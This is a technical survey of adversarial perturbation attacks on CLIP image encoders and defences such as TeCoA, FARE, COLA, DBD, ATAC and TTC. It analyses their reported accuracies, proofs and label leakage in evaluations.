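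Wang and colleagues also searched for the smallest perturbation that changes each prediction. For ViT-B/32 under BIM, the median was 0.004 of the pixel range for the supervised classifier (about one colour step in 255) and 0.001 for CLIP (about a quarter of a step). This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because CLIP misclassifies more clean images, which would lower its median if those images count as needing no perturbation.

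The median perturbation also gives a finer comparison of CLIP models than accuracy at a fixed budget. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the estimated nearest boundary, needed a median perturbation of 0.0002 for the ResNet-50 CLIP and 0.0005 for ResNet-50x16, a much larger version. The larger model's median was more than twice as high, but still only about an eighth of a colour step.

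CLIP lost less accuracy than a supervised model when the attacks were computed on a different network, a supervised ResNet-152. Under the fast gradient sign method, the supervised ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 54.4%, and the CLIP ResNet-50's fell from 59.9% to 53.2%. The supervised ResNet-50 probably has more in common with the ResNet-152.

Wang and colleagues attribute CLIP's vulnerability to the absence of adversarial examples from its training data. Supervised classifiers also trained without such examples, so this explains why CLIP fails but not why it fails sooner than they do. CLIP may fail sooner because its margins between ImageNet classes are smaller. Training on ImageNet labels directly widens these margins, whereas CLIP takes its class text vectors from a text encoder that was never trained to classify ImageNet images.

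### Training the encoder to limit displacement

Adversarial fine-tuning continues training CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. At each step, PGD attacks the current encoder, and training then adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce the damage. The two best-known methods define that damage differently.

**TeCoA** (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the classification loss. It looks for the encoder f that minimises

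the sum over training images of max −log p_y(x + δ),

where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget. (*Robust CLIP* writes p_y without the temperature.) This is the loss that an untargeted attacker maximises. The training turns attacked embeddings towards the text vector of the correct class and away from the text vectors of the other classes. Mao and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

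*Robust CLIP* raises two objections to TeCoA. TeCoA's loss uses only ImageNet's class text vectors, so it does nothing to preserve an image's similarity to other texts. The loss also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores the embedding's length, so that length can change arbitrarily during training. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it does affect larger models that take CLIP's unnormalized embeddings as input.

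**FARE** (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) is the label-free training method from *Robust CLIP* mentioned in the previous section. With f_0 for the original encoder, which stays fixed, FARE minimises

the sum over training images of max ‖f(x + δ) − f_0(x)‖².

The maximum includes δ = 0, so the loss also limits how far the new encoder's clean embedding can drift from the original one. If both the clean and the attacked embeddings stay within a distance r of f_0(x), they are at most 2r apart, so FARE limits how far an attack can displace the embedding.

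The link to classification is the bound on cosine similarity mentioned in the previous section. Write a for the attacked embedding f(x + δ) and b for f_0(x), both before scaling. For any text vector t of length 1,

|cos(a, t) − cos(b, t)| ≤ 2‖a − b‖ / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖).

The left-hand side is at most the distance between a/‖a‖ and b/‖b‖, because t has length 1. That distance is at most the length of the path through a/‖b‖, whose two parts have lengths |‖a‖ − ‖b‖|/‖b‖ and ‖a − b‖/‖b‖. The first part is never longer than the second, so the distance is at most 2‖a − b‖/‖b‖. Exchanging a and b gives the same result with ‖a‖ in the denominator, and the larger denominator gives the tighter bound.

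This bound is too loose to guarantee that many predictions will stay the same. A margin is the difference between two similarities, so it can change by twice as much as either one. To guarantee that a margin of 0.02 stays positive, ‖a − b‖ must be less than 0.5% of the longer embedding's length.

*Robust CLIP* measures how much fine-tuning reduces the distance in practice. On 500 ImageNet images, a 100-step APGD attack at 4/255 moved ViT-L/14 embeddings as far as it could from the original clean ones. The mean squared distance was 903.8 for the original encoder and 81.9 for a FARE encoder trained at 4/255. After taking square roots, the typical distance is about 3.3 times smaller for the FARE encoder, and the bound is tighter by roughly the same factor.

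A smaller distance from the original embeddings does not always mean higher accuracy. For encoders trained at 2/255, the mean squared distance under this attack was 301.9 with TeCoA and 103.9 with FARE, yet TeCoA classified more attacked images correctly at 4/255. Most of TeCoA's distance came from training, since its clean embeddings already had a distance of 236.9.

### How much accuracy the training restores

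The following table gives ViT-L/14's accuracy in percent under the two APGD attacks in *Robust CLIP*. Both adversarial training methods ran for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per update, and used none of the other 13 datasets.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 2/255 | ImageNet: 4/255 | Other 13: clean | Other 13: 2/255 | Other 13: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
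| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training. At a training budget of 2/255, its clean accuracy there exceeds the original model's. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 percentage points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training budget, and their robust accuracies are often close.

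PCAM slightly distorts these averages. The FARE encoder trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% at both attack budgets, as it would if it gave nearly every image the same label, which would make it hard to attack but useless as a classifier. Without PCAM, FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA at 4/255 almost disappears (31.0% against 30.9%), while its lead at 2/255 remains.

Model size matters more after this training. Under attack at 4/255, a ViT-B/32 trained with FARE at 4/255 had 14.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.9% on the other datasets, compared with 33.3% and 32.4% for ViT-L/14. The larger model's higher clean accuracy explains only part of this difference, because on ImageNet it kept 47% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the smaller model kept 29%. This single comparison, with one training method, is only modest evidence that larger CLIP models benefit more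 from adversarial fine-tuning.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarially fine-tuned encoders lose much of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images. In the comparison by Nie and colleagues, TeCoA reduced the average clean accuracy of ViT-B/32 from 60.5% to 39.8%, and FARE reduced it to 45.3%. For ViT-L/14, the average fell from 69.8% to 49.9% with TeCoA and 56.5% with FARE. The losses varied by dataset. ViT-B/32 fell from 80.4% to 24.1% with TeCoA and 38.3% with FARE on Food-101, but lost only 4.1 and 2.1 points on Caltech-101. Both methods use ImageNet for training, which probably has more in common with Caltech-101's objects than with Food-101's dishes.

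The robust accuracies of the fine-tuned encoders in this comparison are implausibly high. Under attack at 1/255, the FARE version of ViT-B/32 averaged 43.7%, only 1.6 points below its clean accuracy. For ViT-B/16, an APGD attack at 4/255 lowered FARE's accuracy on general object datasets from 66.6% to 65.4%. In *Robust CLIP*, attacks at 4/255 cut the FARE encoders' ImageNet accuracy by half or more. Nie and colleagues probably computed the attacks on the original CLIP and then tested every defence on the same perturbed images. If so, the results for undefended CLIP are valid, but those for the fine-tuned encoders measure only how well they withstand attacks computed on another model.

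Liu and colleagues ran closed-loop prompting experiments that are more informative here because the attacker had full access to the defended model. They fine-tuned the encoders on ImageNet for five epochs using two-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 1/255, then tested them using PGD-10 with the same limit. The table shows averages over ImageNet, Caltech-101, Oxford Pets, Flowers-102, FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Cars and SUN397.

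| Encoder | Clean accuracy (%) | Attacked accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.3 | 2.7 |
| TeCoA | 38.3 | 23.6 |
| PMG-AFT | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| FARE | 51.3 | 19.4 |

Among the fine-tuned encoders, FARE has the highest clean accuracy but the lowest attacked accuracy. PMG-AFT, a 2024 method that uses the original model to guide fine-tuning, is 2 to 3 points more accurate than TeCoA on both clean and attacked images.

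The reported loss of clean accuracy varies widely even for the same method. For ViT-B/32, FARE lowers average clean accuracy by 3.6 points in *Robust CLIP* with a training budget of 1/255, by 10.0 points in the table above, and by 15.2 points in the comparison by Nie and colleagues. The datasets differ, but the training budget probably matters too. In *Robust CLIP*, raising it to 4/255 increases the loss to 15.5 points.

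TeCoA's results also depend on training settings. At a training budget of 1/255, its clean ImageNet accuracy is 34.9% in Liu and colleagues' experiments, 54.6% for the ViT-B/32 that Mao and colleagues released, and 70.3% for the version in *Robust CLIP*. A weak result for TeCoA or FARE in a comparison table may therefore reflect the baseline's training settings.

### Leaving the encoder unchanged

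Some newer methods try to avoid this drawback by leaving CLIP's encoders unchanged. Liu and colleagues' method, Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting, trains small additional networks on attacked images. One turns the class text vectors into extra inputs for the image encoder, and another uses the resulting image embedding to adjust the text prompts. The method then combines the predictions from 32 randomly altered versions of the image. On the same seven datasets, it averages 64.4% accuracy on clean images and 57.7% on attacked ones. Its clean accuracy is higher than the original CLIP's, and its robust accuracy is more than double that of any fine-tuned encoder in the table.

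A gain this large needs stronger tests, because random alterations make the gradient noisy, which can hinder a ten-step attack without making the model much harder to fool. The paper proves that the image embedding moves by at most L/(1 − q) times the size of the perturbation, where L is the image encoder's sensitivity to pixel changes and q measures how strongly one round of adjustment affects the next. The measured q is about 0.0001, so the limit is almost exactly L times the perturbation. The theorem rules out extra instability from the loop, but it doesn't show that L is small.

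On DTD, the first round of adjustment raised accuracy from 38.5% to 54.5%, while the image embedding stayed within about two millionths of its final position. That gain must therefore have come from changing the class text vectors.

Nie and colleagues' Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR) needs no training and changes the image instead. It relies on the difference between low spatial frequencies, which carry broad shapes and gradual colour changes, and higher ones, which carry fine detail. Nie and colleagues removed more and more of the higher frequencies from 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far the embeddings moved. Embeddings of clean images and images with random noise changed slowly, while those of attacked images changed sharply, even for attacks at 1/255.

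CSR uses this difference to detect attacks. It blurs the input and compares the embeddings of the input and the blurred version. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CLIP classifies the image as usual. Otherwise, CSR takes three gradient steps within a budget of 4/255 to move the image's embedding toward that of the blurred version and away from that of the attacked input. It keeps the image that best meets both aims.

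Nie and colleagues explain the effect by a bias in CLIP towards middle and high frequencies, where they found about 90% of the gradient's energy for three CLIP models. That share may not indicate a bias, because those bands may contain about 90% of the frequencies. CSR's filter has a radius of 40, and a circle of that radius covers 10% of the frequencies in a 224 by 224 image. If the same circle defines "low" in their measurement, the gradient's energy is spread almost evenly across frequencies. Results for a 336-pixel version of ViT-L/14 fit this reading, because the circle would cover 4.5% of its frequencies and the low band holds 5.2% of the gradient's energy.

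Their attack experiments are stronger evidence that the higher frequencies matter. An attack restricted to low frequencies needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255. Some of this difference could appear even if the gradient were spread evenly across frequencies, because a low-frequency attack has far fewer components to add up.

With PGD-10 at 1/255, CSR raised average accuracy on attacked images from 3.3% to 40.6% for ViT-B/32 and from 1.7% to 64.6% for ViT-L/14, while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.4 and 1.2 points. Some of the gain may come from information about the true class that the attack adds to the image, which the next section discusses. On FGVC-Aircraft, for example, ViT-L/14 with CSR was more accurate on attacked images (32.5%) than on clean ones (25.8%). On ImageNet at 4/255, ViT-B/16 with CSR scored 60.3% under a PGD attack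 that used the true label and 49.7% under a label-free one.

These results also come from attacks that do not try to evade the filter. CSR is weak against attacks whose effect survives blurring. When Nie and colleagues tried one that changes the colours of the whole image, ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet was 3.7% with CSR and 2.2% without it.

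## The direction in which attacked embeddings move

Most measurements of the direction in which an attack moves an image's embedding come from researchers building defences to reverse that movement. Some of these defences classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, mainly because the attacker used the true label to compute the attack.

### The part that can reorder the classes

Let u be the clean embedding, u′ the attacked one and d = u′ − u the displacement. The class text vectors t_1, …, t_C span a subspace, which consists of all their weighted sums. Every displacement splits in exactly one way into

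d = p + q,

where p lies in that subspace and q is perpendicular to it. Since q·t_j = 0 for every class j, the attacked image's similarity to class j is

u′·t_j = u·t_j + p·t_j.

The perpendicular part q therefore changes no similarity, so it cannot reorder the classes. Any component of p that has the same dot product with every class text vector also leaves the order unchanged, because it shifts all the scores equally. An attack can reorder classes only by moving the embedding along the differences between text vectors.

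The embedding always has length 1, so if the part outside the subspace grows, the part inside must shrink. Suppose the inside part shrinks from length 0.4 to 0.2 without changing direction. Every similarity and every margin then halves, so a margin of 0.02 becomes 0.01. The classes stay in the same order, but a smaller change to the embedding is now enough to reverse it.

The class list determines how many dimensions are left for q, the component of the displacement outside the subspace spanned by the class embeddings. The 37 classes of Oxford Pets span at most 37 of ViT-B/32's 512 dimensions, so a random displacement would have about 7% of its squared length in their subspace. ImageNet's 1,000 classes may span all 512 dimensions, leaving none for q. Changing q does not directly increase the classification loss, so an attack on that loss probably produces a displacement with a larger share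 in the subspace than a random one. The objective of an attack that only maximises distance does not favour p, the component inside the subspace.

### Projecting onto a text subspace

Zhu and colleagues propose a defence called COLA (CrOss-modaLity Alignment), which projects the embedding of an attacked image onto a subspace built from descriptions of the classes. The attack is thought to push the embedding out of this subspace, so the projection is meant to remove the damage. But projecting onto the full span of the class text vectors removes only q, which does not affect the ranking. It keeps p, so the classes stay in the same order.

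The appendix to the COLA paper contains the same algebra. Projection preserves the dot products and shortens the embedding, so every cosine similarity grows in magnitude by the same factor. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the margin of the true class grows, but their proof assumes that the true class is already ahead. If the projected embedding has length 0.5, a margin of 0.02 becomes 0.04 and a margin of −0.06 becomes −0.12.

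They also report that attacks on ImageNet images lowered the similarity between the images and their class texts, and that projection restored it to about its original level. This doesn't show that the ranking recovered, since projection can also raise the similarities of competing classes.

A second proof in the paper tries to show that projection brings the similarity between two attacked images closer to the similarity between the clean ones. It assumes that clean image embeddings lie in the text subspace, so that projection leaves them unchanged. The paper gives no evidence for this, and its plots show clean images and texts in separate clusters. The last step of the proof also seems to contain an error. If δ is an image's displacement and δ_p is the part of it in the subspace, the proof's two bounds imply that projection multiplies the distortion by at most ‖δ‖/‖δ_p‖, which is at least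 1. The paper gives the reciprocal, which would mean that projection never increases the distortion.

COLA nevertheless works much better than undefended CLIP. Under a PGD-10 attack at 1/255, it raised ViT-B/32's ImageNet accuracy from 1.1% to 50.0%, and its clean accuracy was 62.8%. At 4/255, it averaged 24.6% on nine other datasets. Two features of the method could change the ranking, which projection onto the full span cannot do.

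COLA uses 50 texts for each class, most of them written by a language model. For Oxford Pets, that makes 1,850 text vectors, which is enough to span all 512 dimensions. If they do, projecting onto their span would change nothing. COLA keeps only the 256 directions that account for most of the texts' squared length. Dropping the other directions can reorder the classes because it also discards some of the differences between their text vectors.

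COLA encodes the image together with four cropped, flipped or resized copies. It then compares these five views with the 50 texts of each class using optimal transport, which finds the way to match two weighted sets that gives the smallest total distance. The distance between a view and a text is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and COLA predicts the class with the smallest total. Projection multiplies each view's similarities by a different factor, so with several views it also changes how much each view counts.

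The views and the matching account for most of the gain in accuracy. Under the C&W attack on four variants of ImageNet, undefended CLIP had an average accuracy of 3.3%. Matching without projection raised it to 30.7%, and projection added another 2.3 points. Under PGD, the largest gain Zhu and colleagues report from projection is a little over 3 points.

Accuracy on both clean and attacked images also rose as they kept more directions, levelling off at about 200. If most of the damage had been in the discarded directions, keeping more of them should have lowered accuracy on attacked images.

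### Where transformed copies of an attacked image lie

Directional Bias-guided Defense (DBD), which Liu and colleagues introduce in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, uses altered copies of the image in a different way. It makes 31 copies of every input:

- 16 with random cropping, resizing and flipping;
- 6 with random noise;
- 3 with JPEG compression;
- 3 with colour values reduced from 8 bits to 3;
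- 3 with a blurring or median filter.

CLIP encodes the copies, and DBD keeps the 16 with the most confident class predictions. Write f_0 for the embedding of the input and f_1, …, f_16 for those of the selected copies. The average shift is

v = [(f_1 − f_0) + … + (f_16 − f_0)] / 16.

DBD then computes a directional bias score, the average cosine between v and each of the 16 individual shifts. If the shifts were equally long and perpendicular to each other, the score would be 0.25. If they are equally long and the score is 0.8, the average cosine between pairs of shifts is about 0.62.

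Cropped, blurred or compressed copies of a clean image scatter around the original embedding and give a low score, while copies of an attacked image all lie to one side of its embedding and give a high score. This is probably because the attack fits the perturbation to the exact pixels of one image. Each transformation weakens the perturbation, so the embedding moves part of the way back along the same displacement.

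If the score is above 0.8, DBD treats the image as attacked and replaces f_0 with f_0 + 2.5v. Otherwise it uses f_0 + v, the average of the selected copies. Liu and colleagues chose both settings on ImageNet's validation images.

To test whether v points the right way, they attacked ViT-B/16 with 100-step PGD at 4/255 and compared v with two other directions. One leads from the attacked embedding to the clean embedding of the same image, and the other to the centroid of the true class, which is the average embedding of its correctly classified clean images. The table gives the average cosine between v and each direction.

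| Direction from the attacked embedding | Oxford Pets | Caltech-101 | Food-101 | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the clean embedding | 0.957 | 0.945 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.951 |
| To the true-class centroid | 0.932 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.892 |

A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the copies give a far better estimate of the direction back than chance would.

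The selected copies do not move the embedding far enough on their own. Across 15 datasets and three attack settings, classifying the average of the selected copies gave an accuracy of 34.8%. Moving 2.5 times as far in the same direction raised it to 92.1%. COLA may recover less accuracy than DBD partly because it compares the views with the texts but does not extrapolate beyond the views.

ATAC, the defence by Su and Balogh, relies on the same pattern with only five copies: a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. It computes "drift vectors", the differences between the input's embedding and those of the copies, and then the average cosine similarity between these vectors and their mean. If this average exceeds 0.85, ATAC corrects the embedding by seven times the mean drift. The average cosine similarity separated clean from attacked images almost perfectly on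 the datasets tested.

The published formula subtracts the copies' embeddings from the input's embedding and adds the difference to the input's embedding, which would move it further from the copies. Since ATAC recovers most attacked images, the sign is probably a misprint.

Changing only the colours of the copies hardly helps. On five datasets, ATAC averaged 76.6% accuracy under attack with flips and rotations, but only 2.7% with random changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Rotation moves the perturbation relative to the encoder's patch grid, while a colour change leaves its spatial pattern in place. Other transformations also work. In DBD's tests, each of the five types gave an accuracy between 82% and 91% when combined with the longer shift.

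### Movement that all images share

The high cosines do not by themselves show that the copies point towards the right class. An attack might move every image in a similar way, for instance out of the region where ordinary photographs lie, and add a smaller movement that depends on the image's class. Write the displacement of image i as

d_i = c + e_i,

where c is the average displacement over all images and e_i is the rest. The shared part c changes the score of class j by the same amount, c·t_j, for every image. It can favour some classes over others, but it contains no information about the class of a particular image. Only e_i can contain that.

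Suppose, using invented numbers, that c has length 0.8 and e_i is perpendicular to it with length 0.3. An estimate that recovered only the shared part, c, would have a cosine of 0.94 with the full displacement, about as high as DBD's, but contain no information about the class. The centroid cosines have a similar weakness. They are highest for Oxford Pets, where the centroids of different breeds are probably close together, so the direction to a wrong breed might score almost as well. Comparing v with the centroids of wrong classes and with the shifts of other images would show how much of the agreement depends on the class.

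The accuracy of the corrected embeddings is better evidence that part of the shift depends on the class. DBD assigned the right breed to 97.1% of the attacked pet images, and a shift common to all of them could hardly produce that accuracy.

A shared movement and a smaller, label-dependent one can therefore occur together. A defence can detect an attack from the agreement between copies alone, whatever the class, but it needs the smaller movement, which the attacker computed from the label, to choose the right class.

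### Why accuracy can be higher on attacked images

With DBD, ViT-B/16 averaged 67.8% accuracy on clean images and 93.8% on attacked images over ten datasets. With ATAC, ViT-B/32 averaged 60.2% and 80.9% over 13 datasets. The difference is especially large on Country211, where CLIP with ATAC classified 16.5% of the clean photographs and 65.6% of the attacked ones by the right country. The perturbation must have supplied information that CLIP could not get from the photograph.

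That information comes from the true label. Suppose the true class has a margin of m over a competitor on the clean image, and the attack lowers this margin by a. If the defence moves the embedding back along the same line by s times the displacement, the margin before rescaling becomes

m − a + s·a = m + (s − 1)a.

With s = 1, the defence restores the clean embedding and its margin. If s is above 1, it overshoots the clean embedding and gives the true class a larger margin than it had before the attack. For example, CLIP might misclassify a clean image with m = −0.03. An attack with a = 0.20 lowers the margin to −0.23, and a correction with s = 1.5 raises it to 0.07, so CLIP now classifies the image correctly.

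This is called label leakage. The attacker pushes the embedding away from the true class, so the opposite direction reveals that class. Both Liu et al. and Su and Balogh offer this explanation, and DBD's results on images that CLIP had already misclassified support it. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16 under 100-step PGD at 4/255. UCF101 is a dataset of human actions.

| Dataset | CLIP on clean images | DBD, attacked: CLIP was right before | DBD, attacked: CLIP was wrong before | DBD, attacked: all images |
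|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 94.2 | 99.6 | 95.8 | 99.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 90.3 | 97.8 | 90.1 | 97.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 73.0 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 97.5 |
| DTD | 53.2 | 99.0 | 84.6 | 92.3 |
| UCF101 | 67.0 | 98.7 | 90.1 | 95.9 |

DBD corrected at least 84.6% of CLIP's original mistakes on every dataset, but only after an attacker who knew the correct labels had perturbed the images. Without an attack, DBD's accuracy over ten datasets was almost the same as CLIP's.

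### Attacks that reveal less about the label

If leakage explains the gain, it should disappear when the attacker doesn't know the true label. Liu and colleagues tested this by attacking each image with CLIP's own prediction in place of the true label. On the five datasets above and FGVC-Aircraft, DBD's average accuracy was 66.8%, compared with 67.5% for CLIP on clean images. With true labels, its accuracies on the same six datasets average 92.4%. Undefended CLIP scored 2.9% under the attack with predicted labels. (The paper lists identical results for this test at 4/255 in one place and 1/255 in another, so the budget is uncertain.)

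DBD thus recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to the attack but does not exceed clean accuracy. When CLIP misclassifies the clean image, the attack pushes the embedding away from that wrong class, and the correction moves it back. The test still leaks a label, because the perturbation reveals what CLIP predicted for the clean image, and recovering that prediction is enough to match clean accuracy.

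Su and Balogh varied how much the attack depends on the true label. The table shows average accuracies in percent over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, Flowers-102, FGVC-Aircraft and DTD. Undefended ViT-B/32 has a clean accuracy of 60.8% on these datasets.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with the true label, 4/255 | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| PGD with the true label, 127.5/255 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
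| PGD that stops at the first misclassification | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 0.2 | 35.4 |
| PGD that maximises embedding distance, no label | 10.0 | 37.5 |

ATAC did better against the attack with a budget of 127.5/255, which allows pixel values to change by up to half their range, than against the one at 4/255. A defence that relied on what remained of the original image should do worse at the larger budget. The larger budget presumably let the attacker push the embedding further from the true class, which made the opposite direction easier to find.

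In the other three tests, ATAC's accuracy was below CLIP's clean accuracy. The attack that stops early still uses the true label, but it displaces embeddings less, so the copies may agree less and ATAC may leave more images uncorrected. The drop from 81.4% to 54.1% therefore cannot be attributed to leakage alone.

The label-free attack gives the best estimate of what ATAC can do without leakage. Against it, ATAC raised accuracy from 10.0% to 37.5%, a real recovery but well short of 60.8%. The size of the correction may be part of the problem. Overshooting the clean embedding helps if the attack moved directly away from the true class, but otherwise it may carry the embedding past the true class on the other side. Repeating the test with smaller corrections would show whether this is the cause. Contrastive Spectral Rectification, the filter-based defence in the previous section, also did worse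 against a label-free attack than against one with true labels, though the gap was smaller.

AutoAttack produces less leakage for a different reason. On DBD's six datasets, accuracy was 69.8% under both AutoAttack and APGD-CE alone, even though APGD-CE uses the true label and the same loss as the PGD attack that gave 92.4%. On the six datasets in the table above, ATAC scored 60.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Both results are close to clean accuracy.

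This is probably because Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for images that the model classifies correctly. An image that CLIP already misclassifies needs no attack, so no information about its true class enters the pixels. If so, much of the difference in accuracy comes from images that AutoAttack leaves unchanged, and the lower accuracy under AutoAttack is weak evidence of the attack's strength.

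### Attacking only the images that CLIP classifies correctly

In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) make this selection by attacking an image only if undefended CLIP classifies it correctly. They pass the other images through the defence unperturbed. They call the usual practice of attacking every image a reporting artefact that inflates the results of defences that correct embeddings.

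DBD's results can be converted approximately to this protocol. On Flowers-102, CLIP classified 73.0% of the clean images correctly, and DBD recovered 99.1% of these after the attack, or 72.4% of all images. The same calculation gives an average of 74.7% over the five datasets in the DBD results table, compared with 75.5% for CLIP on clean images and 96.4% for DBD when the attacker also perturbs the misclassified images. The converted average is a lower bound, because DBD may correct a few unperturbed images.

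Malik and colleagues re-evaluated several other defences under their protocol. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 datasets for ViT-B/32 under PGD-10. TTC is the test-time counterattack of Xing and colleagues, which alters the image to move its embedding away from the attacked position. AOM, Defend-CLIP and ReACT-CLIP move the embedding towards and beyond the average embedding of several noisy copies of the image. ReACT-CLIP also chooses the noise level for each image.

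| Defence | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TTC | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| AOM | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| Defend-CLIP | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

No defence now exceeds undefended CLIP's clean accuracy, but the protocol does not remove all leakage. AOM was more accurate on images attacked at 1/255 than on clean ones. It corrects every image, and a clean image has no attack to reverse, so the correction can make a right prediction wrong. On an attacked image, the perturbation still points away from the true class and can guide the correction.

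ReACT-CLIP shows a similar effect with a longer attack. Under 100-step PGD on nine datasets, its accuracy rose from 59.0% at 1/255 to 64.3% at 16/255. Part of this increase probably comes from detection, because weakly attacked images are harder to distinguish from clean ones and some go uncorrected. A stricter test would combine this protocol with a label-free attack, so that the perturbation contained neither the true label nor CLIP's prediction.

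### Attacks that account for the correction

In all these results, the attacker ignores the defence. Liu and colleagues also tried an attack that optimises through all of DBD. It averages gradients over the random transformations and, when computing them, treats non-differentiable steps as if they left their input unchanged. On Caltech-101, 100 iterations at 4/255 reduced DBD's accuracy with ViT-B/16 to 1.3%. Undefended CLIP still classified 81.1% of the same perturbed images correctly, so DBD's correction caused most of the errors.

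The copies still shifted in a similar direction, with an average directional bias score of 0.89, and about 81% of the attacked images exceeded the detection threshold. But that direction now led away from the true class. A shared direction therefore suggests that someone may have attacked the image, but it does not guarantee that the copies point back to the clean embedding.

Su and Balogh designed two attacks of this kind against ATAC, with a budget of 4/255 and ten steps. The first maximises the loss after the correction while encouraging the copies to shift in the same direction. It reduced ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets from 76.7% to 7.2%. The second attacks plain CLIP while discouraging the copies from shifting in the same direction, so that ATAC leaves the embedding uncorrected. It reduced accuracy only to 24.3%, probably because the copies tend to shift back in the same direction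 more as the embedding is pushed further from the true class.

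## How attacked embeddings respond to added noise

When an attacked image is transformed, its embedding tends to shift back towards that of the clean image. A test that needs less computation adds random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves, regardless of direction. Several defences use this distance to detect attacks. The embeddings of attacked images move less than those of clean images under weak noise, but more under strong noise.

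### Relative drift and false stability

Let f(x) be the image encoder's output before scaling to length 1, and let n be noise whose values lie at random between −r and r. The relative drift of the image x is

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖.

If the noise rotates the embedding without changing its length, a relative drift τ of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of 11.5 degrees. Noise can also raise τ by changing only the embedding's length.

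Xing and colleagues compared the relative drift of clean and attacked images on 16 datasets, using 100 random images from each and attacks at 1/255. With noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the attacked images drifted less on average than the clean ones. The researchers call this "false stability" and suggest that the attack traps the image in a "toxic" neighbourhood. Under stronger noise, the attacked images' drift rose disproportionately, while the clean images' drift rose steadily. These are averages, so they don't show how much the two groups overlap.

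### The first-order explanation

Xing and colleagues explain false stability with a linear approximation. Weak noise n moves the embedding by about J(x)n, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder f with respect to the pixels. PGD follows the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the attacked image x′ lies on a path along which the encoder responds strongly. Random noise has only a tiny component in that direction, so they conclude that it moves x′ less than it moves a clean image, which has no such dominant direction.

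The conclusion does not follow, because random noise has only a tiny component in any given direction at the clean image too. For independent noise values between −r and r, the average squared drift before dividing by the embedding's length is

(r²/3) × the sum of the squared entries of J.

False stability therefore requires this sum, relative to the squared length of the embedding, to be smaller at x′ than at x. A strong response along the path to x′ does not imply a weak response at x′ itself. The attack may end where the loss has flattened out, but this would weaken the encoder's response mainly in the direction that affects the loss, and the sum covers every direction.

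The linear approximation also fails to explain what happens under stronger noise. It makes drift proportional to r, so doubling the noise would double the drift of both clean and attacked images, and could never change which of them drifts more. If drift rises disproportionately, the encoder's response is no longer linear.

In *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*, Brahma and Biswas use this non-linearity to test whether an image has been attacked. Their defence, Defend-CLIP, measures the relative change in drift between two noise levels. If the encoder were linear, this change would on average be the same for every image. In practice, it tends to be larger for attacked images than for clean ones, though the two distributions overlap.

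### Test-time Counterattacks

TTC (Test-time Counterattacks), the defence that Xing and colleagues built on false stability, works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, classify the noisy image.
3. If τ is below 0.2, start from the same noise and take a few PGD steps that push the embedding as far as possible from f(x), within a budget of 4/255.
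4. Average the initial noise and the perturbations after each step, giving later ones more weight, and classify the image with this average added.

With two steps, the last perturbation gets about 87% of the weight. An image that passes the test still has noise added to it, so TTC never classifies the original pixels.

The counterattack has the same objective as the label-free attack on CLIP, and nothing in it refers to the true class. It probably helps because of the way it starts. The gradient of the squared distance ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² is

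2J(x + δ)ᵀ[f(x + δ) − f(x)],

so the first step extends whatever movement the noise has begun. If noise moves an attacked embedding slightly back towards the clean one, as other transformations do, the counterattack carries it further in that direction.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over 16 datasets under PGD-10. The attacker had full access to CLIP but did not know about the defence. TTC took two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against those at 4/255, so it has two clean accuracies. Test-time transformation ensembling combines nine flipped and cropped views of the image.

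| Defence | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 0.1 | 61.5 |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 61.6 |
| Test-time transformation ensembling | 33.3 | 7.8 | 61.8 |
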